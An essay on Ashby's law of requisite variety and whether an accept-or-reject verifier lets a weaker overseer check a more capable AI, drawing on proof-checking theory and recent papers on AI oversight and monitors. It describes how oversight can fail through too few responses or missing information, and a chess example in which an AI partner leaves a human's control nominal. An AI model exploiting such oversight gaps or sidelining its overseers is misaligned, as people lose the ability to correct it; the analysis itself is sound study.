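# Ashby's law and the accept-or-reject verifier

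## Ashby's law and the vocabulary of proof checking

The law of requisite variety sets a limit on how steady a regulator with few possible responses can keep a system that faces many different disturbances. The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby proved it with a short counting argument in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). It became perhaps the best-known result of cybernetics, the study of communication and control in machines and living things.

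Some people also cite the law as a reason to think that a weaker overseer cannot control a more capable AI system. One reply draws on the theory of proof checking, a branch of computer science that studies how a party with little computing power can test the claims of a party with a great deal. On this view, the overseer only has to keep false claims from being accepted, so it does not need to match every move the stronger system makes. Two verdicts, accept and reject, are enough for that task, and random questions make up for what the overseer cannot work out alone. Whether this reply escapes the law's limit or only shifts the required variety somewhere else depends on what the terms on each side mean and on one easily overlooked assumption in the proof.

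### Variety and regulation

Ashby defines the variety of a set as the number of distinct elements in it. The sequence c, b, c, a, c, c, a, b, c, b, b, a has twelve letters but a variety of three. Variety also depends on the observer. A semaphore with two arms that can each take eight positions has 64 combinations, but a distant observer who cannot tell the arms apart can distinguish only 36.

It is often more convenient to take the base-2 logarithm of this number, which gives the variety in bits. A pack of 52 cards has a variety of 5.7 bits. The answer to a yes-or-no question has a variety of one bit, and twenty independent answers have twenty bits, enough to tell apart about a million objects. Multiplying counts corresponds to adding bits. In one of Ashby's exercises, a farmer can distinguish eight breeds of chick (3 bits) but not their sex, while his wife can distinguish the sexes (1 bit)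 but not the breeds. Together they can sort chicks into sixteen classes, or 4 bits.

The book introduces regulation with an example from biology. A mouse trying to escape from a cat may end up in many different states. It is alive in some of them, in various positions, and dead in others. The living states are those in which certain quantities, called the essential variables, stay within limits. A disturbance (D) is anything that threatens to push an essential variable outside its limits, and a regulator (R) is whatever selects a response to each disturbance to prevent this. The outcome is the state in which the essential variables end up.

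A heated water bath is a simple example. Its essential variable is the temperature, and the acceptable range might be 36 to 37 °C. The disturbances include cold draughts, added cold water and cold objects dipped into the bath, and the thermostat is the regulator. Ashby suggests that a buyer could compare two baths by exposing both to similar disturbances for a day and looking at their temperature records. The better bath is the one whose record gives the buyer no information about what happened to it. Similarly, passengers on an aeroplane with a good automatic pilot cannot tell whether the air outside is gusty. A good regulator blocks the flow of variety from the disturbances to the essential variable.

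There is more than one way to block a disturbance. A tortoise's shell reduces blows and bites of every kind to nearly nothing, and the tortoise does not need to know what is coming. A fencer without armour has to watch the opponent and parry each thrust correctly. The law of requisite variety mainly concerns the fencer's kind of defence, in which the regulator learns what the disturbance is and responds to it.

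### A game played on a table

To find what all such regulators have in common, Ashby sets biology aside and describes a game between two players, D and R. Both can see this table:

| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

D moves first and picks a row. R sees the row and then picks a column. The letter where the row and column meet is the outcome. R wins if the outcome is an a and loses otherwise.

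On this table R can always win by answering D's 1 with β, 2 with α, and 3 with γ. R could also force b or c every time, because each letter appears once in every row. Ashby describes R as having complete control of the outcome.

R has that control because R moves second and can fit the response to the disturbance. If R had to choose a column first, a D who knew R's choice could win every round, since each column contains one a and two other letters. If both players moved at the same time and R chose a column at random, R would win one round in three. Ashby points out later in the book that many natural cases of regulation follow the same order: the threat appears, the regulator forms its response, and only then do the two together determine the outcome. For example, a mouse that runs for its hole when a cat approaches is reacting to the threat before the claws strike.

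R can also see the table, an advantage that matters a good deal for proof checking. Knowing that D has played 2 is of no use to a player who does not also know that the a in row 2 stands under α. R can look up the right column without penalty, however large the table is. Ashby discusses impaired regulators separately, such as the driver who cannot see through a wet windscreen (information about the disturbance does not reach R) or the ship with a stuck rudder (R's response does not reach the world). The R of the basic game has no such impairments, so any limit on what it can do also applies to impaired regulators.

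In terms of regulation, the table stands for the part of the world that the regulator has to take as given, and the winning letter stands for the acceptable outcome or outcomes. Many real tables give R less control than the one above. In Ashby's next example, D has five moves and R has four. R can always reach a, can reach b against only some of D's moves, and can never reach c, because no cell contains it.

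D's move can also have several components. A cyclist has to deal with traffic and gusts of wind at once, and a railway signalman faces a whole pattern of arriving trains. Each combination counts as one move by D and has its own row, so the number of rows grows quickly with the number of components.

### The column condition and the counting bound

Tables in general vary too much for any useful theorem about R's prospects, so Ashby considers only tables in which no outcome occurs twice in the same column. This restriction, called the column condition, means that if R keeps the same move, any change in D's move changes the outcome. It does not restrict how the outcomes in one column relate to those in another.

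The book's example has nine rows and three columns. The order of the columns has no bearing on the theorem, and the last two have changed places here:

| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | f | **k** | f |
| 2 | **k** | f | e |
| 3 | m | a | **k** |
| 4 | **b** | b | b |
| 5 | **c** | c | q |
| 6 | **h** | m | h |
| 7 | **j** | d | d |
| 8 | a | **j** | p |
| 9 | l | **h** | n |

A letter may appear several times in a row, as b does in row 4, but never twice in a column.

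A strategy for R is a rule that names one column for each row. R can record a strategy by marking one cell in every row, and the letters in the marked cells are the outcomes that will occur once D has tried every move. (The bold letters show one such strategy.) According to the theorem, if the table has r rows and c columns and meets the column condition, the marked cells must contain at least r/c different outcomes.

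The proof goes row by row. It sets the target aside and assumes that R acts only to minimize the number of different outcomes.

1. R marks a cell in the first row. Call the letter in it k.
2. In the second row R would like to mark k again. The column that R has just used cannot contain another k, by the column condition, so R has to find it in a different column.
3. The same holds in the third row and in every row after that. Each further k uses up a fresh column.
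4. After at most c rows no fresh column remains. The next row forces R to mark a different letter.
5. That letter can serve for at most c rows, for the same reason, and so can every letter after it.

If the marked cells contain v different letters, those letters can therefore cover at most v × c rows. They must cover all r rows, so v × c ≥ r, and v ≥ r/c. Since v is a whole number, it must be at least r/c rounded up. This holds regardless of R's skill or the order in which R works through the rows.

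In the nine-row table r/c is 9/3, so at least three outcomes remain whatever R does. R can get the outcome k in each of the first three rows by choosing β, α and γ in turn. But row 4 has b in every column, so R must accept a second outcome.

Three is a lower bound, and R may not be able to reach it. The best possible result on this table is five outcomes, which the bold cells achieve with k, b, c, h and j. Fewer is impossible because no two of rows 1, 4, 5, 7 and 9 share a letter, so each needs its own. The counting bound gives a necessary condition for good regulation, but a regulator with enough moves to satisfy it can still fail because the outcomes are in the wrong places in the table.

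If R always makes the same move, there are as many possible outcomes as D has moves. With two moves R can at best halve that number, and with three it can at best cut it to a third. To hold the outcome to one value against every disturbance, R needs at least as many moves as D has. If D has r moves and m outcomes are acceptable, R needs at least r/m moves. Ashby gives the example of a press photographer with twenty subjects that differ in exposure and distance. For all the negatives to be equally dense and sharp, the camera must have at least twenty settings. Ashby admits that the law is hardly worth stating for so simple a case, and thinks it is valuable in large systems where intuition fails.

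Division becomes subtraction when one measures variety in bits. Write V_D for the variety of D's moves, V_R for the variety of R's moves and V_O for the variety of the outcomes. Then

V_O ≥ V_D − V_R.

For the nine-row table, V_D is log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, and V_R is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The outcomes therefore keep at least 1.58 bits of variety, which is again three outcomes. The logarithmic form makes it plainer that a regulator must double its number of responses to lower the minimum variety in the outcomes by one bit. Against 1,024 disturbances (10 bits), for example, a regulator with 8 responses (3 bits) leaves at least 7 bits, or 128 outcomes. Ashby sums up the law as "variety can destroy variety", and he also proves a version for disturbances that keep arriving over time, using entropy, Claude Shannon's measure of information.

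### What kind of law it is

Ashby insists that the law "owes nothing to experiment". It states which arrangements of letters in a rectangular table are possible, and he compares it to the fact that four objects can form a square while three cannot. It does not depend on the properties of matter or on how engineers build their machines, so no new circuit or device can overturn it. Observation is needed to find out what the table is in a given case.

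A regulator that does well with few responses therefore cannot refute the law. If it beats the counting bound, either somebody has miscounted the moves or the table does not meet the column condition. The arithmetic holds in both cases, and the open question is whether the situation has the form that the arithmetic assumes.

Popular statements of the law tend to omit this qualification. Heylighen and Joslyn (2001), in *The Law of Requisite Variety* on Principia Cybernetica Web, point out that one frequently cited version, that a control system must always have at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces, does not hold in general, because the surroundings may absorb part of the variety without any action by the controller. A tortoise's shell, for example, absorbs some disturbances without any action by the tortoise.

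### Provers, verifiers and coins

Proof checking, too, involves two parties who move in turn. Goldreich (2008), in *Probabilistic Proof Systems*, calls them the prover and the verifier. The prover makes a claim and tries to convince the verifier of it. The theory sets no limit on how much the prover can compute, but the number of steps the verifier may take can grow no faster than a fixed power of the claim's length. The two may exchange several messages before the verifier accepts or rejects the claim.

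The verifier does not trust the prover. Goldreich observes that if it did, no proof would be needed. The theory does assume that the verifier follows its checking procedure, and all the theory's guarantees depend on that procedure rather than on the prover's good behaviour.

Completeness and soundness make such a procedure useful. Completeness means the verifier accepts true claims when a prover argues for them honestly and well. Soundness means it rejects false claims no matter what the prover does. Either property is trivial to get alone, since a verifier that accepts everything is complete and one that rejects everything is sound.

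Soundness usually allows a small probability of error. The soundness error of a procedure is the highest probability that a prover, using any strategy, can get a false claim accepted. Goldreich's definition requires the verifier to accept a true claim every time, given a suitable prover, and to reject a false one with probability at least one half. The verifier can reduce the error by repeating the procedure with fresh random choices and accepting only if every run succeeds. After k runs, the error is at most 1/2ᵏ.

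Arora and Barak (2007) illustrate this with a taste test in *Computational Complexity*. Marla claims she can tell Coke from Pepsi, and Arthur wants to check. While her back is turned, he pours Coke into one unmarked cup and Pepsi into another, choosing at random which goes on the left. Marla then tastes both and names them. They run the test fifty times, and Arthur believes her if she is right every time.

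Marla is the prover and Arthur the verifier. If she can taste the difference, she gets every round right and Arthur accepts, so the test is complete. If she can't, she can only guess, and she passes each round with probability one half. The soundness error is her chance of passing all fifty rounds by guessing, which is 1/2⁵⁰, or less than one in a quadrillion. Arthur may not be able to taste the difference himself, but he knows which drink is which because he poured them.

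The verifier may also reject a true claim if the taster's palate is imperfect. A taster who names the cups correctly nine times in ten has a real ability, but would pass fifty rounds in a row only about once in two hundred attempts. Arora and Barak's formal definition allows some errors of this kind. It requires the verifier to accept true claims with probability at least two thirds and false ones with probability at most one third. The verifier can then reduce both error probabilities towards zero by repeating the exchange and taking the majority result.

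A verifier's coins are the random bits it uses. In the taste test, the coin decides which cup gets the Coke. The probability in the soundness error is taken over these coins alone, so the guarantee holds however often provers lie and whichever falsehoods they choose, provided they can't predict the coins. If Arthur always put the Coke on the left, Marla could pass without tasting anything. Goldreich points out that without coins, any verifier's questions are predictable, so a prover can prepare all the answers beforehand.

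A verifier's coins may be private or public. Arthur's are private, meaning that Marla never sees how they fell, and the test would be worthless if she did. With public coins, the verifier shows the prover the result of each toss. The prover can use that result to choose its next message, but it cannot change anything it sent before the toss. Computer scientists named the public-coin arrangement after King Arthur and his magician Merlin. As Arora and Barak explain it, Merlin can see every coin King Arthur has already tossed but cannot predict later tosses.

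In terms of the game, the prover plays D and the verifier plays R. The prover's claim or message is the disturbance, the verifier sees it before choosing a response, and regulation succeeds if no false claim is accepted. A message of any length counts as a single move, so a message of n binary digits is one of 2ⁿ possible moves. The analogy is imperfect because R can read the right response to any row from the table without any work, whereas a verifier often has no practical way to work out whether a claim is true.

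## The objection that a weaker overseer lacks the variety it needs

In this objection, an AI system plays D in Ashby's game and its overseer plays R. Suppose the system can produce 2²⁰ distinguishable outputs, a little over a million, and the overseer can only approve or block. If the table meets the column condition, at least 2²⁰/2 = 2¹⁹ (524,288) outcomes remain, so the overseer has removed at most one of the twenty bits of variety.

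Skill cannot improve on this limit, and adding responses helps only slowly. With 2²⁰ possibilities to handle, an overseer with 1,024 responses still leaves at least 1,024 outcomes. Even 2²⁰ is a small number here, since a reviewer who can reply with any string of five letters has almost twelve million possible replies, more than enough to match it. But a passage of 125 characters, at eight bits each, is one of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, and AI systems write whole programs and reports. If a more capable system is one that can do more different things, every gain in capability widens the gap unless the overseer gains as much.

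Leftover outcomes matter only if some of them are bad. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, set a standard by which an overseer fails if even a few are. He drew on several fields to argue that people cannot fully control advanced AI, a much broader claim than anything in Ashby's law. He considers a program that only plays tic-tac-toe fully controllable, because a person can verify its source code. His main concern is a superintelligence that improves itself, and he holds that there is no such thing as partial safety where human survival is at stake.

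### Too few responses

An overseer with many possible responses may still lack the time to give them. Suppose a team of people oversees an AI system that reports truthfully, spots every potential problem and asks for a decision whenever it is unsure. Even under these generous assumptions, the team can answer only so many questions a day. As the system grows, questions may come faster than the team can answer them, and people then lose control of a system that never resisted them. People might instead find ways to think faster and keep up. The number of questions needing a human answer might also stay roughly constant while everything else grows. Or people may need to explain what they want only once, after which the system can do without supervision.

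Explaining human goals to the system once would be manageable if a short description were enough. If the description had to contain about as much information as a copy of a human brain, the system might have to keep consulting people, or simulations of them, on every major decision.

The worry that the team will fall behind comes from counting each new question as a disturbance that needs its own answer. If the number of questions stays constant, the system's growth adds no work for the team, but under this argument a constant number would be luck.

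Ashby also stated the law this way: a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. He compared it to Shannon's result that a correction channel can remove no more noise than the amount of information it can carry. In this argument, AI systems are the source of the noise and human oversight is the correction channel. Suppose a system makes a hundred choices an hour, each among 1,024 options, or 1,000 bits in total. Its overseers send back twenty yes-or-no decisions each hour, or 20 bits. Under the column condition, at least 980 bits of variety remain in the outcomes every hour.

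An overseer can also keep its responses after they have stopped affecting the outcome. *The Queen's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a chess game in which a human and an AI together play Black against another AI. The human may move only the queen, and only after rolling a six. The AI partner makes all the other moves. If it is told to win above all else, its best plan may be to arrange the pieces so that a weak player can do little harm with the queen. The human can still make any legal queen move, but those moves no longer affect the result. The post calls this a difference between de jure and de facto control.

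The post cites Ashby's law as suggesting "fundamental limits to human control over more capable systems". A commenter asked how the law leads to that conclusion, and guessed that the human was the regulator, the AI the disturber, and capability the number of moves available. This reading assumes the column condition as well as the law, and the commenter included that condition when summarizing the law. In the chess game, the AI partner's play also changes what the human's moves can achieve, which a count of available moves leaves out.

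*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that this requires four things, including requisite variety. It distinguishes intrinsic variety, which is what a system can do, from effective variety, which is what it will do in operation. A heater that its owner has set never to run at full power has less effective variety than intrinsic variety. The paper also describes temporal variety, which a thermostat lacks if it measures the temperature once a year, however powerful the heater. It argues that Ashby's law concerns effective variety. If an overseer has the authority to shut a system down but never does so in practice, that option would therefore not count towards the variety the law requires.

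Chin and colleagues also describe how AI can reduce human variety, as when people lose skills they no longer practise or firms cut staff in the mistaken belief that AI can replace them. They add that AI can increase the variety people have to deal with, as when fabricated evidence overwhelms the courts and fake papers overwhelm the journals. People can lose control in these ways without any AI gaining it.

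Their account is not entirely consistent about what the law requires. In one place they write that a system's effective variety must meet the variety of its environment, which suggests a separate response for every disturbance. In another they require only that some appropriate action exist for any plausible state of the environment, which is weaker because one action might be appropriate for many states.

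*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026), a scheme for governing AI agents in large companies, makes the boldest claim, that unaided human oversight "fails structurally" under Ashby's law. It proposes a test that companies could certify. The variety of the human responses, multiplied by the gain from tools that amplify it, must be at least as large as the peak variety of the agents' behaviour. If a supervisor had 50 distinct responses and the agents had 1,000 distinct behaviours, the tools would have to multiply the responses by at least 20. The test counts 1,000 behaviours as 1,000 even if they all call for the same response, so it assumes that each behaviour needs its own.

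Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, is more cautious. Janssen argues that an audit of a system at a single point in time cannot be the only form of oversight, because it acts once while AI agents that choose their own path keep producing new behaviour. Janssen describes this as "an application, not an information-theoretic proof", and grades the claim as a defensible but contestable inference. The inference depends on the assumption that the new behaviour will call for responses that the audit did not already provide.

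### Too little information

An overseer with plenty of responses still has to know which one to use. *The Law of Requisite Knowledge* presents an extension of Ashby's law, due to Aulin, that takes this into account:

H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R) − K.

H is entropy, which equals variety in bits when all the possibilities are equally likely. E is the resulting state of the essential variables, and K is whatever the surroundings absorb, as the tortoise's shell does. H(R|D) is the uncertainty that remains about the response R once the disturbance D is known. A completely ignorant regulator chooses its response without regard to the disturbance, so H(R|D) equals H(R), the two terms cancel, and its responses achieve nothing.

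The difference H(R) − H(R|D) is the mutual information I(D;R), the number of bits that the response carries about the disturbance. Leaving K aside, the bound becomes

H(E) ≥ H(D) − I(D;R).

This is because, under the column condition, each disturbance leads to a different outcome for any fixed response. Someone who knows the response is therefore exactly as uncertain about the outcome as about the disturbance, and that uncertainty is H(D) − I(D;R). Someone who doesn't know the response is at least this uncertain about the outcome.

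The mutual information cannot exceed the variety of the responses. It also cannot exceed the information about the disturbance that reaches the overseer, because processing cannot recover a distinction that the input lacks (the data-processing inequality). Suppose the disturbances and the responses both have 20 bits of variety, but the overseer receives a report with only 3 bits of information about the disturbance. At least 17 bits of variety then remain in the outcomes.

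Li and Lu (2026), in *A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems*, build a similar requirement into a mathematical model. An overseer's resolving power, which they define as the number of classes of disturbance it can tell apart, must cover the diversity of behaviour that the AI system actually shows. They measure this diversity in bits as log₂(1 + MS), where M is the scope of the system's tasks and S is its capability on a scale from 0 to 1. With M = 1,023, a fully capable system has a diversity of 10 bits and a half-capable one about 9. Greater capability makes the system harder to oversee, but only up to a ceiling set by the scope of its tasks. In the model, if the overseer's resolving power falls short, oversight decays faster and eventually collapses.

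The model is theoretical, and Li and Lu concede that their conclusion about scope may not hold if diversity follows some other formula. They also require the overseer to distinguish every kind of behaviour, including kinds it would treat alike. They do not count experiments in which weak supervisors bring out the abilities of stronger models as a counterexample, because those supervisors are teaching rather than guarding. A weak supervisor can give a useful training signal without covering everything its student might do.

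*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) provides some experimental evidence on how missing information affects AI judges, which are language models that check the output of other language models. In one case, a user asked what homeowners typically pay to add a storey. The system looked up three passages and replied that they did not settle the question. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the same judge also saw the passages, it flagged the answer because one passage gave a price range per square foot.

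Access to the source material improved judging more than paying for a better judge did. On one benchmark, three judges whose prices differed by a factor of ten or more scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source material (0.5 is chance) and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Feedback from an uninformed judge could also make work worse. When a model revised its work on the advice of a judge that could not see the instructions, the share of requirements it met fell from 84% to 70%. Telling the model to revise without giving it any feedback brought the share to 87%.

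These experiments support the existence of a limit more strongly than they support any formula for it. Kumar and colleagues broke their predictions into 83 testable clauses before running the experiments. Of the 81 clauses they tested, 32 met the standard set beforehand, and most of the numerical predictions drawn from the theory failed. A judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source found 98% as many errors as it did with the whole source. In Kumar and colleagues' view, a judge has enough information if it can tell apart the cases that deserve different verdicts, which takes much less than telling apart every possible output.

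### Why missing information is the harder problem

The argument from too few responses assumes that if an overseer gives the same response to two different disturbances, the essential variables will take two different values, and regulation will therefore be imperfect. Heylighen and Joslyn state this assumption explicitly on Principia Cybernetica Web. Without it, the number of responses does not settle whether the overseer can succeed. The same page mentions a bacterium that copes with a complex environment of food and poisons although it has only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement.

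The argument from too little information does not need that assumption. It requires only that two situations look the same to the overseer but call for different responses. Janssen gives an example with two AI agents in one company. The first is allowed to read confidential files about a deal, and the second is allowed to send messages to the trading desk. A log shows that the first agent read the files and the second sent a message. This was a breach if the message contained something from the files, but the log does not record where the message's contents came from. The log can therefore be the same whether or not there was a breach.

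An overseer that has only the log must treat both histories the same way, however many verdicts it can choose from. Choosing at random does not help either. If the overseer approves such a log with probability p, it wrongly approves the guilty history with probability p and wrongly blocks the innocent one with probability 1 − p, so the two error probabilities always add up to one. To do better, the overseer needs information that differs between the two histories, such as a record that traces the message back to its sources.

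## Why two verdicts can be enough

Suppose the verifier has the information to tell every true claim from every false one. The objection that it has too few responses would still seem to apply, because it has only two verdicts and the prover can make an enormous number of claims. The column condition determines whether two verdicts are too few, and a table with eight rows is large enough to test it.

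### The verifier's outcome table

Suppose the prover chooses one of eight claims, of which the first four are true and the last four are false. The verifier sees the claim and accepts or rejects it. The outcome is right if the verifier accepts a true claim or rejects a false one, and wrong otherwise.

| Claim | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (true) | right | wrong |
| 2 (true) | right | wrong |
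| 3 (true) | right | wrong |
| 4 (true) | right | wrong |
| 5 (false) | wrong | right |
| 6 (false) | wrong | right |
| 7 (false) | wrong | right |
| 8 (false) | wrong | right |

With eight rows and two columns, the counting bound would require at least 8/2 = 4 different outcomes. But the table contains only two, so the bound cannot apply. The column condition fails because each column contains "right" four times and "wrong" four times.

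Ashby dealt with tables like this in a short extension of the law, in which each outcome occurs k times in a column instead of once. Only one step of the proof changes. A single outcome could originally serve for one row in each of the c columns, and so for c rows at most. It can now serve for k rows in each column, or kc rows in all. To cover r rows, the regulator therefore needs at least r/(kc) outcomes. In bits,

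V_O ≥ V_D − log₂ k − V_R.

The eight claims have 3 bits of variety, log₂ 4 is 2 bits, and the two verdicts have 1 bit. The minimum variety of outcomes is therefore 3 − 2 − 1 = 0 bits, which means a single outcome, so the law in this form allows perfect regulation.

(Ashby's printed formula ends in log V_R, although he already measures the varieties as logarithms. The extra logarithm looks like a slip. It would make the minimum 3 − 2 − 0 = 1 bit for this table, and the verifier can do better than that. Principia Cybernetica Web restates the formula without it.)

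The bound allows perfect regulation but does not guarantee that any strategy achieves it. Here, accepting a claim if and only if it is true does, because it gives "right" in every row. The opposite strategy, accepting a claim if and only if it is false, also leaves a single outcome, but that outcome is "wrong". Both strategies satisfy the bound because it limits only the number of outcomes.

Ashby's theorem covers provers and verifiers at any scale, although he did not write about them. The overseer from the earlier example can only approve or block an AI system's 2²⁰ possible outputs. If half of the outputs deserve approval and the outcome is whether the overseer judged correctly, the minimum falls from 19 bits to 20 − 19 − 1 = 0. An uneven split does not raise it, because k is then the size of the larger group, which is more than half of the total.

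The extension helps less when the overseer cannot judge everything. In the earlier example, a system makes a hundred choices an hour, each among 1,024 options, and its overseers return twenty yes-or-no decisions in that time. If half of the options are acceptable each time, log₂ k is 9 bits per choice, or 900 bits an hour. The minimum variety left in the outcomes falls from 980 bits to 1,000 − 900 − 20 = 80 bits, one for each of the eighty choices that nobody judged. The overseers need a capacity of 100 bits an hour instead of the 1,000 that the original law would require, but they have only 20.

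### A verifier that always rejects

A common reply to the objection is that an overseer only has to avoid accepting false claims. Taken literally, this needs only one verdict, because a verifier can meet the standard perfectly by rejecting everything without reading it. Suppose the only essential variable is whether the verifier accepts a false claim, and call the outcome safe if it does not. The "reject" column then contains "safe" in all eight rows. A single response has a variety of log₂ 1 = 0 bits and k is 8, so the minimum is 3 − 3 − 0 = 0 bits.

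One of Ashby's exercises illustrates this with a table in which D has five moves, R has four, and R wants the outcome a. One column has a in its first four rows and b in the fifth. If D never makes its fifth move, R can win every time by choosing that column, without looking at D's move. Ashby concludes that when a column contains repetitions, R's play "need not be discriminating". A verifier that always rejects is undiscriminating in this sense, since it avoids accepting anything bad by also rejecting everything good.

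Ashby also mentions that a weak regulator can sometimes succeed if the standards are lowered, a solution he considers somewhat trivial. Giving up on true claims altogether would be one way to lower them. To be worth anything, the reply must therefore include completeness, the requirement that the verifier also accept true claims.

Ashby's scheme can include this second requirement because it allows a target to have several conditions. His example is a thermostat that must usually keep the temperature between 36 and 37 °C and must bring it back to that range within a minute if something displaces it by ten degrees. The verifier's conditions are that it never accepts a false claim and never rejects a true one. Accepting is therefore unsuitable in rows 5 to 8 and rejecting in rows 1 to 4, so no single verdict suits all eight claims. The extended bound confirms this. With one response it gives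 3 − 2 − 0 = 1 bit, or at least two outcomes, one of which must be "wrong". The second requirement thus raises the number of responses needed from one to two.

Completeness in proof checking lets a verifier reject a true claim if the prover gives a flawed argument for it, so it is slightly weaker than a ban on rejecting true claims. The verifier still needs two verdicts, because it must accept some messages and reject others.

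### Counting suitable responses

Requisite variety can be defined more directly, without the column condition, as the size of the smallest set of responses that contains a suitable one for every disturbance. If the verifier only has to avoid false acceptances, "reject" is enough, and the requisite variety is one. If it must also accept true claims, it needs both "accept" and "reject", and the requisite variety is two. Both results agree with those from the extended law.

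Another of Ashby's exercises shows that a regulator can need fewer responses than there are disturbances. A butler is expecting one of three dinner guests but does not know which. Mr. A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs. B only gin or brandy, and Mr. C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar holds whisky, gin and sherry. Sherry suits both men and gin suits Mrs. B, so two drinks are enough for the three possible guests. The whisky gives the butler a third response but no extra control, because none of the guests drinks it. He still has to find out who has arrived before he pours.

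This way of counting might seem to make Ashby's law empty. Anyone can sort outcomes into good and bad, and Ashby himself divides the states of the essential variables this way. If sorting alone reduced the number of responses a regulator needs, the law would never constrain any regulator.

Ashby's example of a press photographer shows that satisfying the extended bound is not enough to guarantee good outcomes. The photographer has twenty subjects, and each needs a different camera setting. If each negative counts as either good or bad, every setting produces one good negative and nineteen bad ones, so k is 19. With only two settings, the extended bound is 20/(19 × 2), or about 0.53, which allows a single outcome. This is correct, because the photographer can spoil all twenty negatives by choosing a wrong setting each time, but it doesn't help produce good ones. Getting twenty good negatives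 still takes twenty settings.

The number of responses a regulator needs depends on how many disturbances each response can suit. If no response suits more than s disturbances, a regulator facing r of them needs at least r/s responses. Each camera setting suits one subject, so the photographer needs 20/1 = 20 settings. Each verdict suits four of the eight claims, so the verifier needs 8/4 = 2 verdicts. The two cases differ because acceptance is the correct response to every true claim and rejection is the correct response to every false one, not because outcomes are called good or bad.

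The objection therefore needs the premise that different outputs call for different responses, as well as a premise about how many things an AI system can do.

### What the verifier leaves to the prover

Someone who distrusts the two-outcome table can write a more detailed one in which each outcome records both the claim and the verdict, so that accepting claim 1 and accepting claim 2 are different outcomes. This table has sixteen outcomes, and none occurs twice in a column. The column condition therefore holds, and the original law requires at least four outcomes to remain. Eight actually remain, because no two rows have an outcome in common.

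The objection is right that a great deal of variety remains in the outcomes, but this variety does not harm the verifier. Eight of the sixteen outcomes are acceptable, namely accepting claims 1 to 4 and rejecting claims 5 to 8. A verifier that judges every claim correctly produces exactly those eight, so the detailed table and the simple one describe the same perfect regulation.

A correct verifier ensures that any claim it accepts is one of the four true ones, but the remaining variety lets the prover choose which. That choice amounts to the 2 bits that log₂ k subtracts from the requirement. The verifier needs less variety under the extended law because the prover makes every choice among claims that count as equally good.

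Suppose each of eight claims states that a different computer program sorts lists correctly, and four of the claims are true. A user who cares only about correctness can let the prover choose among the four correct programs. If two of those are far too slow, however, the user will want the verifier to reject them. The verifier must then accept only programs that are both correct and fast. Two verdicts are still enough, with two programs to accept and six to reject, but the verifier has more to check.

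A verifier needs more than two responses only when claims that pass the check need different treatment. If one program is safe to run anywhere and another is safe only on an isolated computer, the user cannot know from an acceptance alone where to run each one, so the verifier needs a third response.

Having many descriptions of a problem is different from having many responses to it. The management theorist Stafford Beer (1989) observes in *The Viable System Model* that mental illnesses vary enormously and that psychiatrists have a vast number of names for them, but only a handful of treatments. He concludes that finer naming does not help to manage the illness. If each patient did well on one of the treatments, a handful would be enough, however many names there were. The difficulty comes from patients whom no available treatment suits. A verifier does not have that difficulty in the eight-claim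 table, because every claim is either true or false, so one of the two verdicts is always suitable.

Beer also proposed that when a regulator has too little variety, someone must attenuate the greater variety, amplify the lesser, or do both. Attenuation means reducing the variety before it reaches the controller. A verifier that sorts eight claims into true and false attenuates 3 bits to 1. It then has one verdict for each of two classes of claim, which satisfies even the popular version of the law, that every disturbance needs its own response. A defender of the law could reasonably say that the verifier was never a counterexample to it.

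But this attenuation takes work, unlike the tortoise shell's. To sort a claim correctly, the verifier has to find out whether it is true, which is its whole job. The term "attenuation" describes the result but doesn't explain how a limited verifier could achieve it.

### An easy table and a limited law

Ashby set aside tables with repeated outcomes because they make R's game "too easy to be of interest". In the tables he kept, R has to identify D's exact move. The verifier only has to determine whether the claim belongs to the true half or the false half of the table. Its game is easy in Ashby's sense, so he would probably have excluded it.

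Choosing the right verdict is easy only for a player who can read the table, as Ashby's R can. A verifier often cannot, and this is the main difficulty in proof checking. Ashby removed that difficulty from his game so that he could study the number of moves.

Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls Ashby's law a limited tautology rather than a generally applicable law. He argues that treating it as an empirical truth ignores a wide class of phenomena that contradict it and may lead designers to miss options for effective controllers. He does accept it as one strategy among others, suited to certain control problems. A designer who assumes that every possible claim needs its own response could easily miss the option of an accept-or-reject check.

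Ashby would not have objected much to the word "tautology", since he held that the law does not depend on experiment. Beer answered the charge by saying that "all mathematics is either tautologous or wrong". He told those who found the law too obvious to mention that managers constantly act as if it were false. He thought monetary controls lacked the variety to regulate an economy and police procedures lacked the variety to suppress crime.

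Beer's examples, though, need more than the arithmetic of Ashby's law. To show that a tax authority has too few responses, one would have to count the ways of evading tax and also show that no single rule defeats a large number of them. Dewhurst's criticism is strongest against this step from a count to a conclusion about a real system. It is weaker against the theorem itself, because the extended version predicts that two verdicts can be enough, so the verifier does not contradict it.

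An entry on Principia Cybernetica Web distinguishes two interpretations of the law that are easy to confuse. The first is that a regulator must have at least as much variety as the disturbances. The verifier is a counterexample to this as a general rule. The second is that the amount of appropriate selection a regulator can make depends on the information available to it, and that too little information leads to arbitrary decisions. This limit also applies to the verifier.

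The limit is easy to calculate for the eight-claim table. Assume that the prover is equally likely to make each claim. Someone who knows both the verdict and whether it was right can narrow the claim down to four possibilities, which leaves 2 bits of uncertainty. It follows that

H(E) ≥ H(D) − log₂ k − I(D;R) = 3 − 2 − I(D;R).

For the outcome to be right every time, H(E) must be zero, so the verdict must carry at least one bit of information about the claim. If the outcomes did not repeat, it would have to carry three. A verdict that does not depend on the claim carries no information about it and leaves a full bit of uncertainty about the outcome. A verifier that always rejects and one that tosses a coin both give such verdicts, and each is right half the time.

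The bit also has to indicate whether the claim is true. Suppose the verifier can see only whether a claim's number is odd or even, and accepts the odd ones. Its verdict carries the required one bit about the claim. But two of the four odd-numbered claims are true, as are two of the four even-numbered ones, so the verifier is again right only half the time.

### One bit of selection at a time

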